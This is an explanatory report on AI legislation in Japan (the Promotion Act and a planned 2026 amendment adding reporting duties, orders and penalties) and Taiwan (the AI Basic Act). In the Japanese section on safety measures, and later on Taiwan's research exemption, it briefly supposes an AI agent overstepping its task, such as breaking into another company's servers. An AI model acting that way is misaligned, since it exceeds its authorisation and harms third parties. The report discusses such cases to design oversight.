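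Businesses also have the AI Guidelines for Business, which predate the Act. Version 1.2 appeared on 31 March 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本のAI法制* (2026), a newsletter from a group of law firms. The firms warn companies that the Act's lack of penalties does not mean they can do nothing, because the two sets of guidelines together form a practical code of conduct. Some sectors also have their own guidelines, such as the education ministry's on generative AI in schools, and the Cabinet Office expected more to follow.

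### Why Japan chose a promotion act

The government's outline of the bill (2025) supports its two reasons for legislating, slow adoption and public anxiety, with survey figures:

| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| People who think existing rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
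| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

Japan ranked twelfth in the world for private investment in AI in 2023, with about $0.7 billion, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States.

Japan has reasons to worry about slow adoption. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about a fifth in 30 years, or roughly 15 million people, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI政策の現状* (2026), a set of slides on AI policy. Real wages per person rose only about 3% over 30 years, compared with about 50% in the United States. The slides also cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by an average of 17.2%, equivalent to the work of about 12 million people. A government that expects this much from AI will be reluctant to pass rules that might slow its adoption.

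In the survey, 77% of respondents wanted regulation, but the government proposed an act with almost none. It expected guidelines, public education and examples of good use by the state to reassure people instead. In its briefing, it cited a 2024 poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than worried, while about 70% of those who had not were more worried than hopeful.

This poll is weaker evidence than it looks. Using AI may make people more hopeful, but hopeful people are also more likely to try it. Even if familiarity reduces worry, that doesn't show the risks are under control. People who want regulation may want someone to be able to stop a harmful system, and public education doesn't provide that.

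The government's other main argument was that existing laws already prohibit most harmful uses. Its briefing gives four examples of misuse:

- training a model on instructions for writing malicious software, so that people without expertise can produce it
- knowingly training on pirate websites without preventing the model from producing similar works
- imitating someone's voice to commit fraud
- typing customers' personal data into an AI service without knowing who will receive it

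The first and third fall mainly under criminal law, the second under copyright law and the fourth under privacy law. Product safety law also covers some of the most dangerous machines. For example, the transport minister sets the conditions of use for each automated driving system, and the vehicle must record whether the system was working.

This approach has advantages. A fraud victim needs the same protection whether or not the caller used AI, and the police and the privacy regulator already have powers to act. It also spares companies from complying with two sets of rules for one product.

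But existing laws have gaps where AI makes difficult things easy. The second plan calls for guidelines on how tort law applies when someone copies a person's voice without permission, and for a study of whether unfair competition law needs amending. The larger gap is that, although criminal law can punish a person who uses a general model for an attack, no law in this list requires the developer to test beforehand whether the model could help with one.

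Even if existing law was mostly sufficient, the government argued that it needed a new act because AI passes from research to use so quickly that policy has to deal with both together. It had justified the headquarters in the same way. It modeled the act on a 2014 act on health and medical strategy, which also combines principles, a plan and a headquarters to bring research into use. This helps explain why Japan's AI law resembles an industrial strategy more than a safety law.

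### What parliament asked for

Committees in both houses of parliament adopted supplementary resolutions with the bill. Such resolutions set out how parliament wants the government to apply a law, but have no legal force. The lower house's cabinet committee adopted 15 points on 24 April 2025, and the upper house's adopted 20 on 27 May. The upper house passed the bill by majority vote the next day, as The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) reported.

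In their resolutions, both committees partly supported the bill's light approach. They wanted officials to protect trade secrets when investigating or advising companies, and not to demand too much work or disclosure from them. But both committees doubted that advice would always be enough. The lower house committee asked the government to study effective measures against companies that ignore guidance on matters that could involve serious risk. The upper house committee made a similar request without limiting it to serious risks, and added foreign companies, which Japanese officials find harder to influence.

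Both committees also asked the government to consider regulation if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, and to make any such rules stricter where the risk is greater. That would add risk tiers, which the Act lacks.

Both committees also wanted research on alignment (methods of making AI act in line with human values and purposes) and stronger action against sexual deepfakes, especially of children. The upper house committee said that public bodies and companies should not use AI as an easy excuse to cut staff. It also asked for a study of how data centres can coexist with their neighbours, who may lose sunlight or suffer from waste heat.

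The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and to act on the results where necessary, but sets no date. According to the Cabinet Office's briefing, the drafters wanted this clause to cover both risks that had become apparent since the Act took effect and risks that officials expected to emerge. The government could therefore tighten the law before an accident happened, and was planning to do so by November 2026.

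## Japan's inquiries into AI companies and its plan for penalties

Japan's plan to tighten its law stems partly from the government's experience with Article 16 of the Promotion Act, which lets it look into how companies develop and use AI. Some companies did not cooperate with these inquiries, as a Cabinet Office working group noted in its November 2026 outline for an amended law. The working group proposed that the state should be able to demand reports, issue orders and punish companies that ignore them.

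### How Article 16 works

Article 16 has the heading "Research and Study". In Japanese Law Translation's English version, it gives the national government four tasks:

- collect information on trends in AI development and use, in Japan and abroad
- analyse cases in which people's rights and interests suffered because someone developed or used AI for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods
- consider measures in response
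- use the results to give guidance, advice and information to research bodies, businesses and others, or "take other necessary measures"

If criminals use a voice-cloning service to imitate people's grandchildren on the phone and ask for money, the police pursue the criminals. Under Article 16, officials can study how the service made the fraud possible, ask the company whether it checks that a voice's owner has consented, and advise it to add such a check. The company can ignore the questions and the advice, because its duty to cooperate under Article 7 carries no penalty.

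"Other necessary measures" probably covers only further informal steps, such as asking a trade association to warn its members, because Japanese authorities need a specific legal basis to impose duties on companies or punish them.

The idea behind Article 16 came from the study group that prepared the law. According to *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025), an official overview of its interim findings, the group wanted the state to follow up its inquiries with guidance and advice to businesses and the public. It reached this view after seven meetings and hearings with 15 researchers, companies and others. It also wanted the government to keep studying what further rules future risks might require.

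### Companies that did not cooperate

Very little is public about the inquiries. The fullest account of the working group's outline is the Japanese news article *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (日本時事新聞, 2026), which quotes it at length. According to the article, the working group wrote that the government had conducted inquiries under Article 16 and that in some cases businesses had not cooperated. The working group did not name the businesses or identify the inquiries.

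The outline therefore leaves open what prompted each inquiry, what officials asked, and whether the companies refused outright, replied late or withheld some of the material. The right remedy depends on these details. If a foreign company never replied, the problem is that Japanese officials cannot easily reach it. If a company answered everything except questions about its trade secrets, better confidentiality rules might have been enough.

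The working group's members had discussed the weaknesses of Article 16 at their first meeting, on 28 October. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reports their comments from the official minutes, which omit the speakers' names. One member said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Another opinion was that Article 16 presupposes that an infringement has already happened, raising the question of whether officials can ask for a report when there is only a danger of one.

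Under the Article, only the analysis of individual cases depends on an infringement. The government can collect information on trends at any time, so officials may ask a developer about a new model before it has harmed anyone, but they cannot require an answer. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, asking before any harm occurs is much more useful than asking afterward.

Parliament's committees had already asked the government in 2025 to study measures against companies that ignore its guidance. The outline mentions uncooperative businesses only once and gives no numbers, so the remark is weak evidence by itself. The working group mainly argued that the dangers had grown. It cited rising concern since 2026 about AI facilitating cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and about serious harm from AI that behaves unexpectedly. It also noted that the EU and California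 already impose duties on developers.

### From the prime minister's instruction to a draft

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced the review on 10 July 2026, at the meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters that approved the draft second basic plan. According to *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's record of the meeting, she said the government would review the Act and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI, and would strengthen the AI Safety Institute. Evaluating models would go beyond Article 16, which is mainly about learning from cases and trends.

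The detailed work began in the autumn:

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 October | Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara asks Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI strategy, to press ahead with the review |
| 28 October | The working group's first meeting, on the limits of existing law |
| 11 November | Second meeting: six companies give their views, and officials present a four-part draft |
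| 18 November | Third meeting, held by circulating papers: a five-part outline |
| 27 November | The government presents the outline of a bill |

The working group has seven members, none of them from a consumer organisation. Its chair is George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. The others are two professors, two practising lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

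At the first meeting, Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office, said that a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation was no longer enough. Members had reservations about both. Some warned against using AI law for every risk when privacy law or sector laws could deal with it, and said that companies would become overcautious if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. A contrasting comment was that sector laws apply close to the point of use, so no rules cover the stage when a company develops and experiments with a model.

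For the second meeting, officials turned this discussion into a grid, dividing AI by capability and risks by type:

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain capability | Strong need for binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

A very capable chatbot that gives biased advice on hiring would be in the top right box, because bias is not the kind of risk the officials had in mind. A small model trained only to write malicious software would probably be in the bottom left. In both cases the government would rely on existing measures, such as employment law for the chatbot and criminal law for the small model.

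The officials also gave priority to providers of AI services over users, because sector laws do not cover providers, while criminal law and sector laws already deal with much of what users might do wrong.

Three of the four boxes depend partly on guidelines, which are also changing. A separate expert group at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body for digital technology, is revising the list of risks in the AI Guidelines for Business. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), the group moved from a draft list to a draft classification in three meetings between August and October, and the secretariat's papers were not public for any of them. Companies whose AI stays outside the new law will therefore depend on guidelines whose revision they can follow only through summaries.

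### What the law would contain

The outline of 18 November set out five items for the law:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety | A duty to take measures against the specified risks |
| Reports | A duty to report serious harm, and a power for the state to demand reports |
| Recommendations and orders | Powers for the state to intervene over safety measures |
| Penalties | For breaching the reporting duty or an order |
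| AI Safety Institute | A larger role |

The working group wanted to keep Japan's basic policy of promoting AI. It thought it would be inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, or to cover all the risks of AI in one law. It proposed binding rules only where existing law is inadequate because the risk is unknown or the harm could be on a scale not seen before.

**Safety measures.** After the November meetings, the news agency Kyodo, as relayed by IT之家, gave examples of what companies would have to do. They would have to ensure that their AI refuses questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent it from overstepping its task, for example by breaking into another company's servers. Refusing dangerous questions protects against malicious users but does little to stop an AI agent from overstepping while it works for an honest user. Preventing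 that requires limiting what the agent can access and monitoring what it does.

The four-part draft of 11 November had a single item on reports to the state. A week later the working group had split it in two. Companies would report serious harm when it happened, and the state could also demand information. The group considered it essential for the government to get information quickly when serious harm had occurred or might occur. Including harm that might occur would answer the member who had asked whether officials could act on a danger alone.

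**Penalties.** The working group described its penalties as indirect. The law would not punish a company for what it did or failed to do in developing or using AI. It would punish a company that did not respond when the state asked for a report or told it to act. For a company whose model turns out to help attackers, the proposal would change the position as follows:

| Situation | Under the present Act | Under the proposal |
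|---|---|---|
| Officials want to know what happened | They ask, and the company may decline | They demand a report, and refusal can lead to a penalty |
| The company's safety measures are inadequate | Guidance or advice | Recommendation |
| The company does nothing | More advice | Order |
| The company ignores the order | No order is possible | Penalty |

The outline is not entirely clear about when penalties would apply. In explaining its approach, the working group attached them to ignoring a recommendation or a request for a report, but in its list of items for the law, it attached them to breaching the reporting duty or an order. In Kyodo's later report, an order comes between the recommendation and the penalty, which suggests that ignoring a recommendation would not be punishable.

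It is less clear what would happen to a company that hid a serious accident. If penalties apply only when a company defies a request, it could stay silent without risking a penalty until officials learned of the accident some other way. The bill could prevent this by making deliberate failure to report a separate offence, which the list of items seems to allow.

There are good reasons for indirect penalties. Nobody can yet define adequate safety for a very capable model precisely enough to punish a company for falling short, and through a recommendation the company learns what the state expects before it faces any sanction. Companies are also more likely to report accidents if doing so does not expose them to immediate punishment. South Korea's safety duties work similarly, since its ministry can fine a company only after it has disobeyed an order.

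The drawback is that a recommendation, a deadline, an order and another deadline could take weeks, while an AI agent can break into a computer system in hours. At the first meeting, members raised emergency orders and direct punishment for cases involving public safety, but neither is among the five items. An emergency order would fit the scheme fairly easily, because the state could skip the recommendation when a danger is immediate and still punish only companies that disobey.

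### Which AI it would cover

The working group wanted rules only for AI capable of playing a core part in causing serious harm of the kinds that had become prominent since parliament passed the Act. These were cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption. The group would consider exempting services whose design makes them low-risk, such as those that do only one specialised job.

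The rules would cover a sufficiently capable AI service only if people in Japan also used it "to a certain extent". The working group reasoned that a Japanese law should cover only AI that could cause serious harm in Japan, and that companies need to be able to tell that they have duties. The outline includes foreign services that meet this usage condition. Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

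A test based on Japanese users could miss models that endanger Japan. An attacker abroad could use a model with no Japanese users to help shut down a Japanese hospital. The test would also miss a model that a company is still testing and has not released. One member pointed out that no rules covered development and experiments, and the outline would mostly leave that gap open because it focuses on service providers. Still, Japan would find it hard to enforce duties against a company that does no business there.

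Most Japanese companies would have little to do. When a company builds another firm's model into its product, the working group thought it reasonable for the model's original provider to take the safety measures. It wanted the government to be cautious about imposing the same duties on the company using the model if the law already ensures the model's safety. For example, a travel agency whose booking assistant runs on an American model would not have to test whether the model can give instructions for making nerve gas.

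This reasoning works only if there is an original provider who has taken the measures. Many companies use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a member of the working group pointed out that it may not be clear who developed one. If a Japanese company runs such a model on its own servers and sells access to it, that company may be the only provider officials can find. A company that removes a model's safeguards before selling it has also done more than incorporate it. The bill will need to treat both companies as providers, or others could easily avoid the law by downloading a model.

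### A larger role for the AI Safety Institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the IPA. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, also sits on the government's expert panel on AI strategy, the working group's parent body, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). The Promotion Act's chapter on government measures does not mention the institute.

The institute's role has grown step by step without a change in the law. In 2025 the Cabinet Office planned for it to conduct technical evaluations of AI models based on the government's guidelines, according to *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, an overview of the guideline under Article 13. By April 2026, the Cabinet Office had listed strengthening the institute as one of six themes for revising the basic plan, in *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). A working group had discussed it three times in February and March. In October, Kihara called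 for strengthening the institute further, according to *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), a record on the Prime Minister's Office's website.

The November outline would put a larger role for the institute into law, but does not settle how large. The working group noted that the institute already evaluates the safety of AI models. However, the institute has no right to examine them, and none of the five items would give it access to a company's model. The power to demand reports might let officials ask for a developer's own test results, but the developer chooses what to test and how to describe the results, and the institute would need the model itself to check them.

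The amended law might also lead some companies to show the institute less. A company that lets the institute test its model currently risks little because the government can only offer advice, but after the amendment the results could lead to a recommendation and then an order. That is a reason to give the institute a legal right of access at the same time as the government gains the power to issue orders, so that testing does not depend on companies' goodwill.

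The institute might also help decide which models the law covers. At the first meeting, officials compared the training-compute thresholds in the EU with those in California and other US states. Members replied that the compute needed for a given ability would fall, and that the law should also classify models by measuring what they can do. The institute is the obvious candidate to do that measuring.

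### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from the Japanese companies NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, and from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It asked them about the risks of AI, including cyberattacks and terrorism, what they were doing about those risks, and what rules they thought necessary. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI. According to summaries by 日本時事新聞, the papers from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions differ on how much the law should require.

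**Anthropic** wanted the most regulation. It told the working group that developers' voluntary efforts were insufficient, and supported clear rules and government supervision, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish or submit risk reports every six months. It also wanted a single evaluation and a single report to be valid in several countries, and reports under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima AI Process to count towards the legal duty.

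The outline includes incident reports and has a similarly narrow scope. Its five items do not include regular risk reports, so officials might learn about a model's dangers only after something goes wrong or if they think to ask. The working group also wanted Japan's rules to fit with those abroad, to spare global companies extra work, but it did not go as far as Anthropic's request that countries accept each other's evaluations.

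**Google** advised against a "rigid approach" and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company offers its AI to the public. If the government did require incident reports, Google wanted them to match existing reports on cyber incidents and to cover only cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted the same safety standards for every provider, regardless of its size, its country or whether its models were open-weight.

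The draft gives Google part of what it wanted. The working group agreed to avoid duplicate reporting, but it also wanted information when serious harm might occur, as well as after damage was done. The outline does not specify whether the safety duty begins before release, although a duty to make a model refuse dangerous questions would achieve little if the company could wait until after launch. On equal treatment, the draft covers foreign companies but exempts services with few users in Japan, so a small provider could avoid duties that a larger one has, even if their models are equally capable.

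SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, was most concerned about competition. It argued that companies that took precautions in Japan would bear more of the burden if the rules did not cover services from foreign companies or foreign servers. It also wanted officials to request only the information they needed and to protect trade secrets.

The outline largely adopts these points. It covers foreign services and calls for confidential information to be handled carefully, because much of what developers know about building advanced models is secret. But it does not require large foreign operators to appoint a local representative, as South Korea does. Without one, an overseas company with no Japanese office might be able to ignore an order as easily as a question under Article 16.

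The companies may have had less influence than this overlap suggests. The outline came only a week after their hearing, and on 28 October members of the working group had already raised enforcement abroad and the need for clear criteria. Each company also favoured rules that would suit its own position. Anthropic's preference for rules on frontier developers would spare smaller companies but bind Anthropic itself, which makes its support for regulation somewhat more credible.

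### What is still open

The working group had not decided the capability level at which the duties begin, which is the most important threshold in the scheme. A compute threshold would leave out very capable models that fall below it, as in Korea. Capability tests would cover those models, but the tests would need frequent updating, and a company might not know whether the law applied until it had the results. Japan could use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which models have duties. The working group also had not decided how much use in Japan would bring a service under the law.

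The outline does not specify the type of penalty or its maximum. Officials had shown the working group the maximum penalties in the EU and California, which are far higher than Korea's. A penalty as low as Korea's would hardly influence a company the size of Google, particularly since the proposal would punish only companies that had already decided to defy the government. The plan's effect would depend heavily on whether the state could also restrict a service in Japan, and the outline's reported contents do not include such a power.

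The date of the bill is uncertain too. After the 11 November meeting, Kyodo, as relayed by IT之家, reported that the government planned to announce its overall scheme by the end of the year. On 27 November, Jiji Press reported only that the government aimed to finalise the bill early and submit it to parliament. Parliament's ordinary session normally opens in January, so lawmakers could debate the bill in the first half of 2027. The wider programme of AI reforms, which includes professional licensing and contracts made by AI agents, runs to about June 2027, when the government expects to prepare its third basic plan.

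## What Taiwan's Basic Act requires, and of whom

Taiwan's Basic Act requires even less of companies than Japan's Promotion Act, which requires businesses to cooperate with government policy. It places almost no obligations on the private sector. Li and Hsiung say it places none, but its rule on warnings for high-risk products is hard to read as an instruction only to ministries.

### How the bill changed on the way

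The cabinet was slow to take up the bills that legislators had been proposing since 2019. *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act* (Yu, Hsieh and Liu, 2026) attributes this partly to a "wait-and-see" strategy of watching how other countries regulated AI. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which promotes and funds research, published the government's draft on 15 July 2024. The paper gives the date as April 2024, but MODA's account and a legislator's remarks later that year both give the July date.

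A private foundation for AI law had written its own draft. In *人工智慧倫理規範的立法*, Wang Chi-Hsuan compared the ethical principles in the two drafts and found that neither set differed much from those of other major countries. Legislators and the cabinet later disagreed more about which body should be in charge than about the principles.

The NSTC sent its draft to the cabinet on 22 October 2024. More than a month later, Ko Ju-chun of the opposition Kuomintang complained in the legislature about the delay and asked about rumours that the cabinet had heavily rewritten the text. NSTC minister Wu Cheng-wen replied that officials were still checking related guidelines and laws and that the direction had not changed much, according to the news site BlockTempo.

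On 26 February 2025 the cabinet transferred the bill to MODA. Chang explains that AI raised questions of national security and high-risk systems, and that MODA was already responsible for risk management and data governance. The cabinet wanted MODA to see the bill through the legislature and interpret the law afterwards. Legislators held hearings from April, the cabinet submitted its bill on 28 August, and the Act passed on 23 December.

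The bill changed considerably in those last four months. The comparison below draws on Chang and on *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), a summary by the law firm TIPLO.

| Matter | Cabinet's bill, August 2025 | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Central authority | None | NSTC |
| National AI committee | None | Chaired by the premier |
| Body that ministries consult when existing rules have a gap | The digital authority | NSTC |
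| Clashes between rules | No provision | Officials favour new technologies and services |
| Checks on AI-driven decisions | Government may set standards and mechanisms for verification, traceability or accountability | No such article |

Six groups of legislators had proposed naming the NSTC as central authority, although Chang notes that Taiwanese basic acts usually don't name one. The cabinet also had reservations about the committee, telling legislators in May 2025 that existing arrangements between ministries could handle an emergency. The legislature insisted on both the committee and a central authority, and returned the central role to the NSTC, from which the cabinet had taken the bill. Yu and colleagues think this choice built an "innovation-oriented ethos" into the Act.

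The rule on clashes, in Article 11, came from a bill by Ko and 36 other legislators. The legislature dropped the bill's sentence saying that the state should amend other laws if necessary, but kept a phrase telling the government to "provide fair use" for AI development. Fair use is the right to use a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Chang objects that the government cannot provide it, because only the legislature and the courts decide when it applies. Another group of legislators wanted to make protecting intellectual property one of the Act's principles. The legislature left this out, and Chang infers that it did so because some feared the principle would hold AI back.

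The article on checks that was removed from the cabinet's bill would have let the government set standards to make AI-driven decisions easier to verify and to keep under human control. The article only gave the government an option, so deleting it removed no one's duty, but it was the bill's most specific provision on human control. A bill from the Taiwan People's Party, a smaller opposition party, also called for traceable AI and failed.

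### The definition and the seven principles

Article 3 defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and that uses machine learning and algorithms to produce, from inputs or sensors, predictions, content, recommendations or decisions affecting a physical or virtual environment. According to *「人工智慧基本法」簡介* (Chou 周, 2026), an introduction for the ethics centre of National Taiwan University Hospital, the definition draws on the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Read literally, it leaves out a program that follows only hand-written rules, such as one that rejects every benefit claim above a fixed income. The Act does not define developers, operators or users, whereas Korea's law needs to because it gives them duties.

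Article 4 sets out seven principles:

- **Sustainable development and well-being:** social fairness, care for the environment, and training that helps people adapt to AI
- **Human autonomy:** respect for basic rights and cultural values, with human oversight
- **Privacy and data governance:** collecting as little personal data as possible, while opening non-sensitive data for reuse
- **Cybersecurity and safety:** protection against threats and attacks
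- **Transparency and explainability:** appropriate disclosure or labelling of what AI produces
- **Fairness and non-discrimination:** avoiding biased algorithms as far as possible
- **Accountability:** responsibility within organisations and towards society

Article 4's opening words make all of these, including labelling, principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI, so a company that publishes an unlabelled AI-generated picture does not break the article. According to Chang, the cabinet's explanatory notes on accountability mention developers, deployers and end users. The drafters therefore did expect companies to carry some responsibility, but they left later rules to define how much. In March 2026, MODA drafted guidelines on labelling AI-generated content and deepfakes, Yu and colleagues report.

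### The government's tasks

Most of the other articles promote AI or prepare people for it. The summary below follows the official text:

| Articles | The government's task |
|---|---|
| 7, 8 | Teach AI skills and ethics; encourage cooperation on talent, technology and infrastructure |
| 9, 10 | Budget generously within its means; subsidise, invest and give tax breaks; publish a yearly report on results |
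| 11 | Support the development and testing of AI; ministries may set up test environments for new products |
| 12 | Cooperate with other countries and with the private sector |
| 13 | Open and share data; improve the data available for AI |
| 14 | Avoid unnecessary use of personal data; build data protection into AI by design and by default |
| 15 | Protect workers, close skill gaps, help people who lose their jobs because of AI |

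Article 9 sets no minimum budget, so funding depends on the cabinet's priorities. SETN's *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議* (2026) reports that in 2026 the cabinet approved a four-year plan worth more than NT$130 billion (about US$4 billion) for computing infrastructure, AI applications, talent and "sovereign AI". Sovereign AI means AI that Taiwan builds on its own data and values. The yearly report in Article 10 is one of the few tasks in the Act whose neglect would be easy to notice.

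**Data.** Under Article 13, the data the government supplies should let AI reflect Taiwan's cultural diversity while protecting intellectual property. MODA's separate draft bill on data sharing defines government data as anything that agencies produce "or acquire". Chang warns that this could include books or photographs that an agency holds but does not own, which the agency could then release to AI developers without the owners' permission.

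**Labour.** Article 15 first requires the government to use AI to protect workers' rights. Labour inspectors might, for instance, use it to find unpaid overtime. The article does not limit employers' use of AI to rank or dismiss staff. People who lose their jobs because of AI are entitled to expect help finding work that suits their abilities, but the article does not mention compensation. According to Yu and colleagues, the labour ministry has promised to issue guidelines under which employers would inform workers when they introduce AI. These planned guidelines are currently Taiwan's closest equivalent to the Korean bill on AI that manages workers.

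Article 5 makes the best interests of children and adolescents a principle for the government but adds no specific task, so ministries have to decide what it means in practice. The Taipei Times reported in May 2026 that the premier, Cho Jung-tai, wants schoolteachers to use AI to teach and assess their pupils. Korea lists student assessment among its high-impact fields, whereas in Taiwan the education ministry decides whether this use is high-risk.

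### Who is in charge

The Act divides responsibility among several bodies, and the one with the highest title has relatively little to do with risk.

| Body | Role under the Act |
|---|---|
| NSTC | Central authority; secretariat of the national committee; advises ministries on gaps in existing rules |
| MODA | Risk classification framework; evaluation tools; advises ministries on which products are high-risk |
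| Sector ministries and regulators | Identify high-risk products and write risk rules in their own fields |
| National AI Strategy Special Committee | Coordinates and supervises national AI policy; sets the national AI development programme |
| City and county governments | Local authorities |

A hospital with a question about diagnostic software would therefore go to the health ministry, and a bank would go to the financial regulator. The Act gives neither the NSTC nor MODA the power to investigate or fine companies. MODA has the most technical work and has already issued the first version of the risk framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its guide to Taiwanese rules.

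This arrangement leaves decisions to officials who know their industries. A bank's credit model and a hospital's triage software can fail in different ways, and one ministry would struggle to understand both. The drawback is that no ministry is clearly responsible for a general chatbot, which gives medical, legal and financial advice in the same conversation. Several ministries could each assume that another is responsible for it.

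The committee is meant to prevent this sort of confusion. Under Article 6 the premier chairs it, and its members include scholars, civic groups, companies, ministers, and heads of city and county governments. It must meet at least once a year and hold an extra meeting in an emergency. Yu and colleagues think similar bodies in neighbouring countries probably inspired it. Unlike Japan's headquarters, where only ministers are members, Taiwan's committee also includes outsiders.

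The cabinet announced the committee on 21 May 2026, and it first met on 23 June. Cho told members to coordinate policy and set a clear direction for the development programme, which the NSTC is drafting. The committee chose education, medicine, finance and justice as demonstration fields for sovereign AI, according to the Central News Agency's *卓榮泰定調主權AI* (2026). An error in these fields can seriously harm someone, so the ministries that have to regulate such AI will also be promoting it.

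The committee takes over some of the work of a coordination meeting on digital law that the cabinet set up in 2023. That meeting had four groups, on AI law, personal data, data sharing and digital services, each made up of the relevant ministries. The committee can press ministries to finish their rules, but the Act gives it no power to compel companies.

### Whether the Act binds companies

Chang reads the Act as Li and Hsiung do. The second paragraph of Article 5 poses a difficulty for that reading. Once the ministry for a sector has consulted MODA and found that an AI product or system is a high-risk application, it "should clearly display" (應明確標示) precautions or warnings. The Act uses the same verb, 應, throughout to introduce the government's own tasks, and lawyers often translate it as "must" or "shall".

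A ministry cannot readily put a warning on a product it does not make. Accordingly, Tseng and Cheng, in *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, tell clients of the law firm Lee and Li that all products classified as high-risk must carry clear warnings. Yu and colleagues read the provision the same way.

There are still good arguments for treating it as an instruction to ministries. The sentence begins with the government's duty to children, and the next paragraph requires MODA to supply evaluation tools so that ministries can "handle" the matter. More importantly, the Act does not specify who must add the warning. If the health ministry found that a symptom-checking app was high-risk, the app's American developer, its Taiwanese distributor and the clinic that recommends it to patients could each argue that the duty belongs to one of the others. If nobody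 adds a warning, the Act provides for no fine or corrective order.

Article 5 probably places a duty on companies, but that duty is not yet in effect. It does not apply to a product until a ministry has classified that product, and even then the ministry needs another law to enforce it. For an app that counts as a medical device, for example, the ministry could use the law on medical devices. Li and Hsiung's summary is therefore accurate about a company's position before classification, but too broad as a description of the text.

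Ministries may also find it hard to create duties under Article 16, which directs them to write risk-based management rules where their sectors need them. Chang points out that, under Taiwanese administrative law, a ministry can issue regulations that bind the public only if a statute authorises them, and only within that authority. Article 16 does not specify what duties or penalties the rules may contain. A ministry that wants to fine companies will therefore need to use its existing sector law or ask the legislature for a new one. Otherwise it can write guidelines or help an industry write its own code of conduct, which the same article encourages.

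Article 16 gives the government no power to stop an AI application that other laws allow. Under its final provision, ministries should restrict or prohibit applications that cause the harms listed in Article 5, which include injury, damage to national security or the environment, discrimination and false information. But they must do so "in accordance with laws and regulations", and Article 5 describes the harms as breaches of relevant laws.

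Companies may still have financial reasons to follow the Act's principles. Yu and colleagues report that the NSTC already requires research grant recipients to assess the trustworthiness of their AI and disclose their datasets. They expect companies with documented tests to have an advantage in public procurement and export markets. A company seeking government grants or contracts thus has more reason to follow the principles than one that only sells to consumers.

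### Liability and redress

Article 17 requires the government to clarify who is liable for high-risk AI and under what conditions, and to set up mechanisms for relief, compensation or insurance. It does not give injured people a new legal claim, so a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system has to sue under ordinary law and may have to work out whether the hospital, the software company or the doctor was at fault.

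The choice between relief, compensation and insurance matters a great deal to that patient, because a compensation fund could pay without proof of fault, while a liability rule would only make it clearer whom to sue. The article leaves this choice to the government and sets no separate deadline for it, so only the general deadline for reviewing laws could apply.

Research is exempt until its "actual application". The exemption ends when developers test a system in a real environment or use their results to provide a product or service. A hospital that tries out software on old scans would be exempt, but not if it used the software on patients during a trial. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that uses its own unreleased model internally, because the Act does not define "actual application". If such a model damaged another company's systems, the developer could argue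 that it was still doing research, and the victim could reply that the damage proved the model was already operating in a real environment.

### No category for frontier models

Taiwan's Basic Act has no category for frontier models, the most capable general systems. It sets no compute threshold or capability test, and it has no separate rules for general-purpose AI. It singles out only high-risk applications, which it leaves ministries to identify.

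Yu and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that detailed rules for fast-moving technologies such as large general models soon become outdated, and that the same model poses different risks when it summarises internal documents than when it assesses credit. Korea's difficulties with its 10^26 threshold support the first point. The second applies well to harm that depends on the setting, such as an unfair loan decision, but less well to a model that can find weaknesses in a power grid's software, because that danger comes from the model's abilities and exists before any ministry has an application to classify.

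National security was one of the cabinet's reasons for moving the bill to MODA, and Article 5 lists it among the interests the government should protect. Yet the Act gives officials no right to information from developers. A company does not have to disclose that it is training a very capable model, test the model for dangerous abilities or report an accident. The committee must hold an extra meeting after a major incident, but it might first learn of the incident from the press.

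### Two years to bring other laws into line

Article 18 requires government bodies to review the laws and administrative measures they are responsible for. Where these conflict with the Act, or where no law applies, the government should complete the necessary changes within two years of the Act taking effect, or by mid-January 2028. According to TIPLO's summary, the cabinet's bill called for a review but set no deadline.

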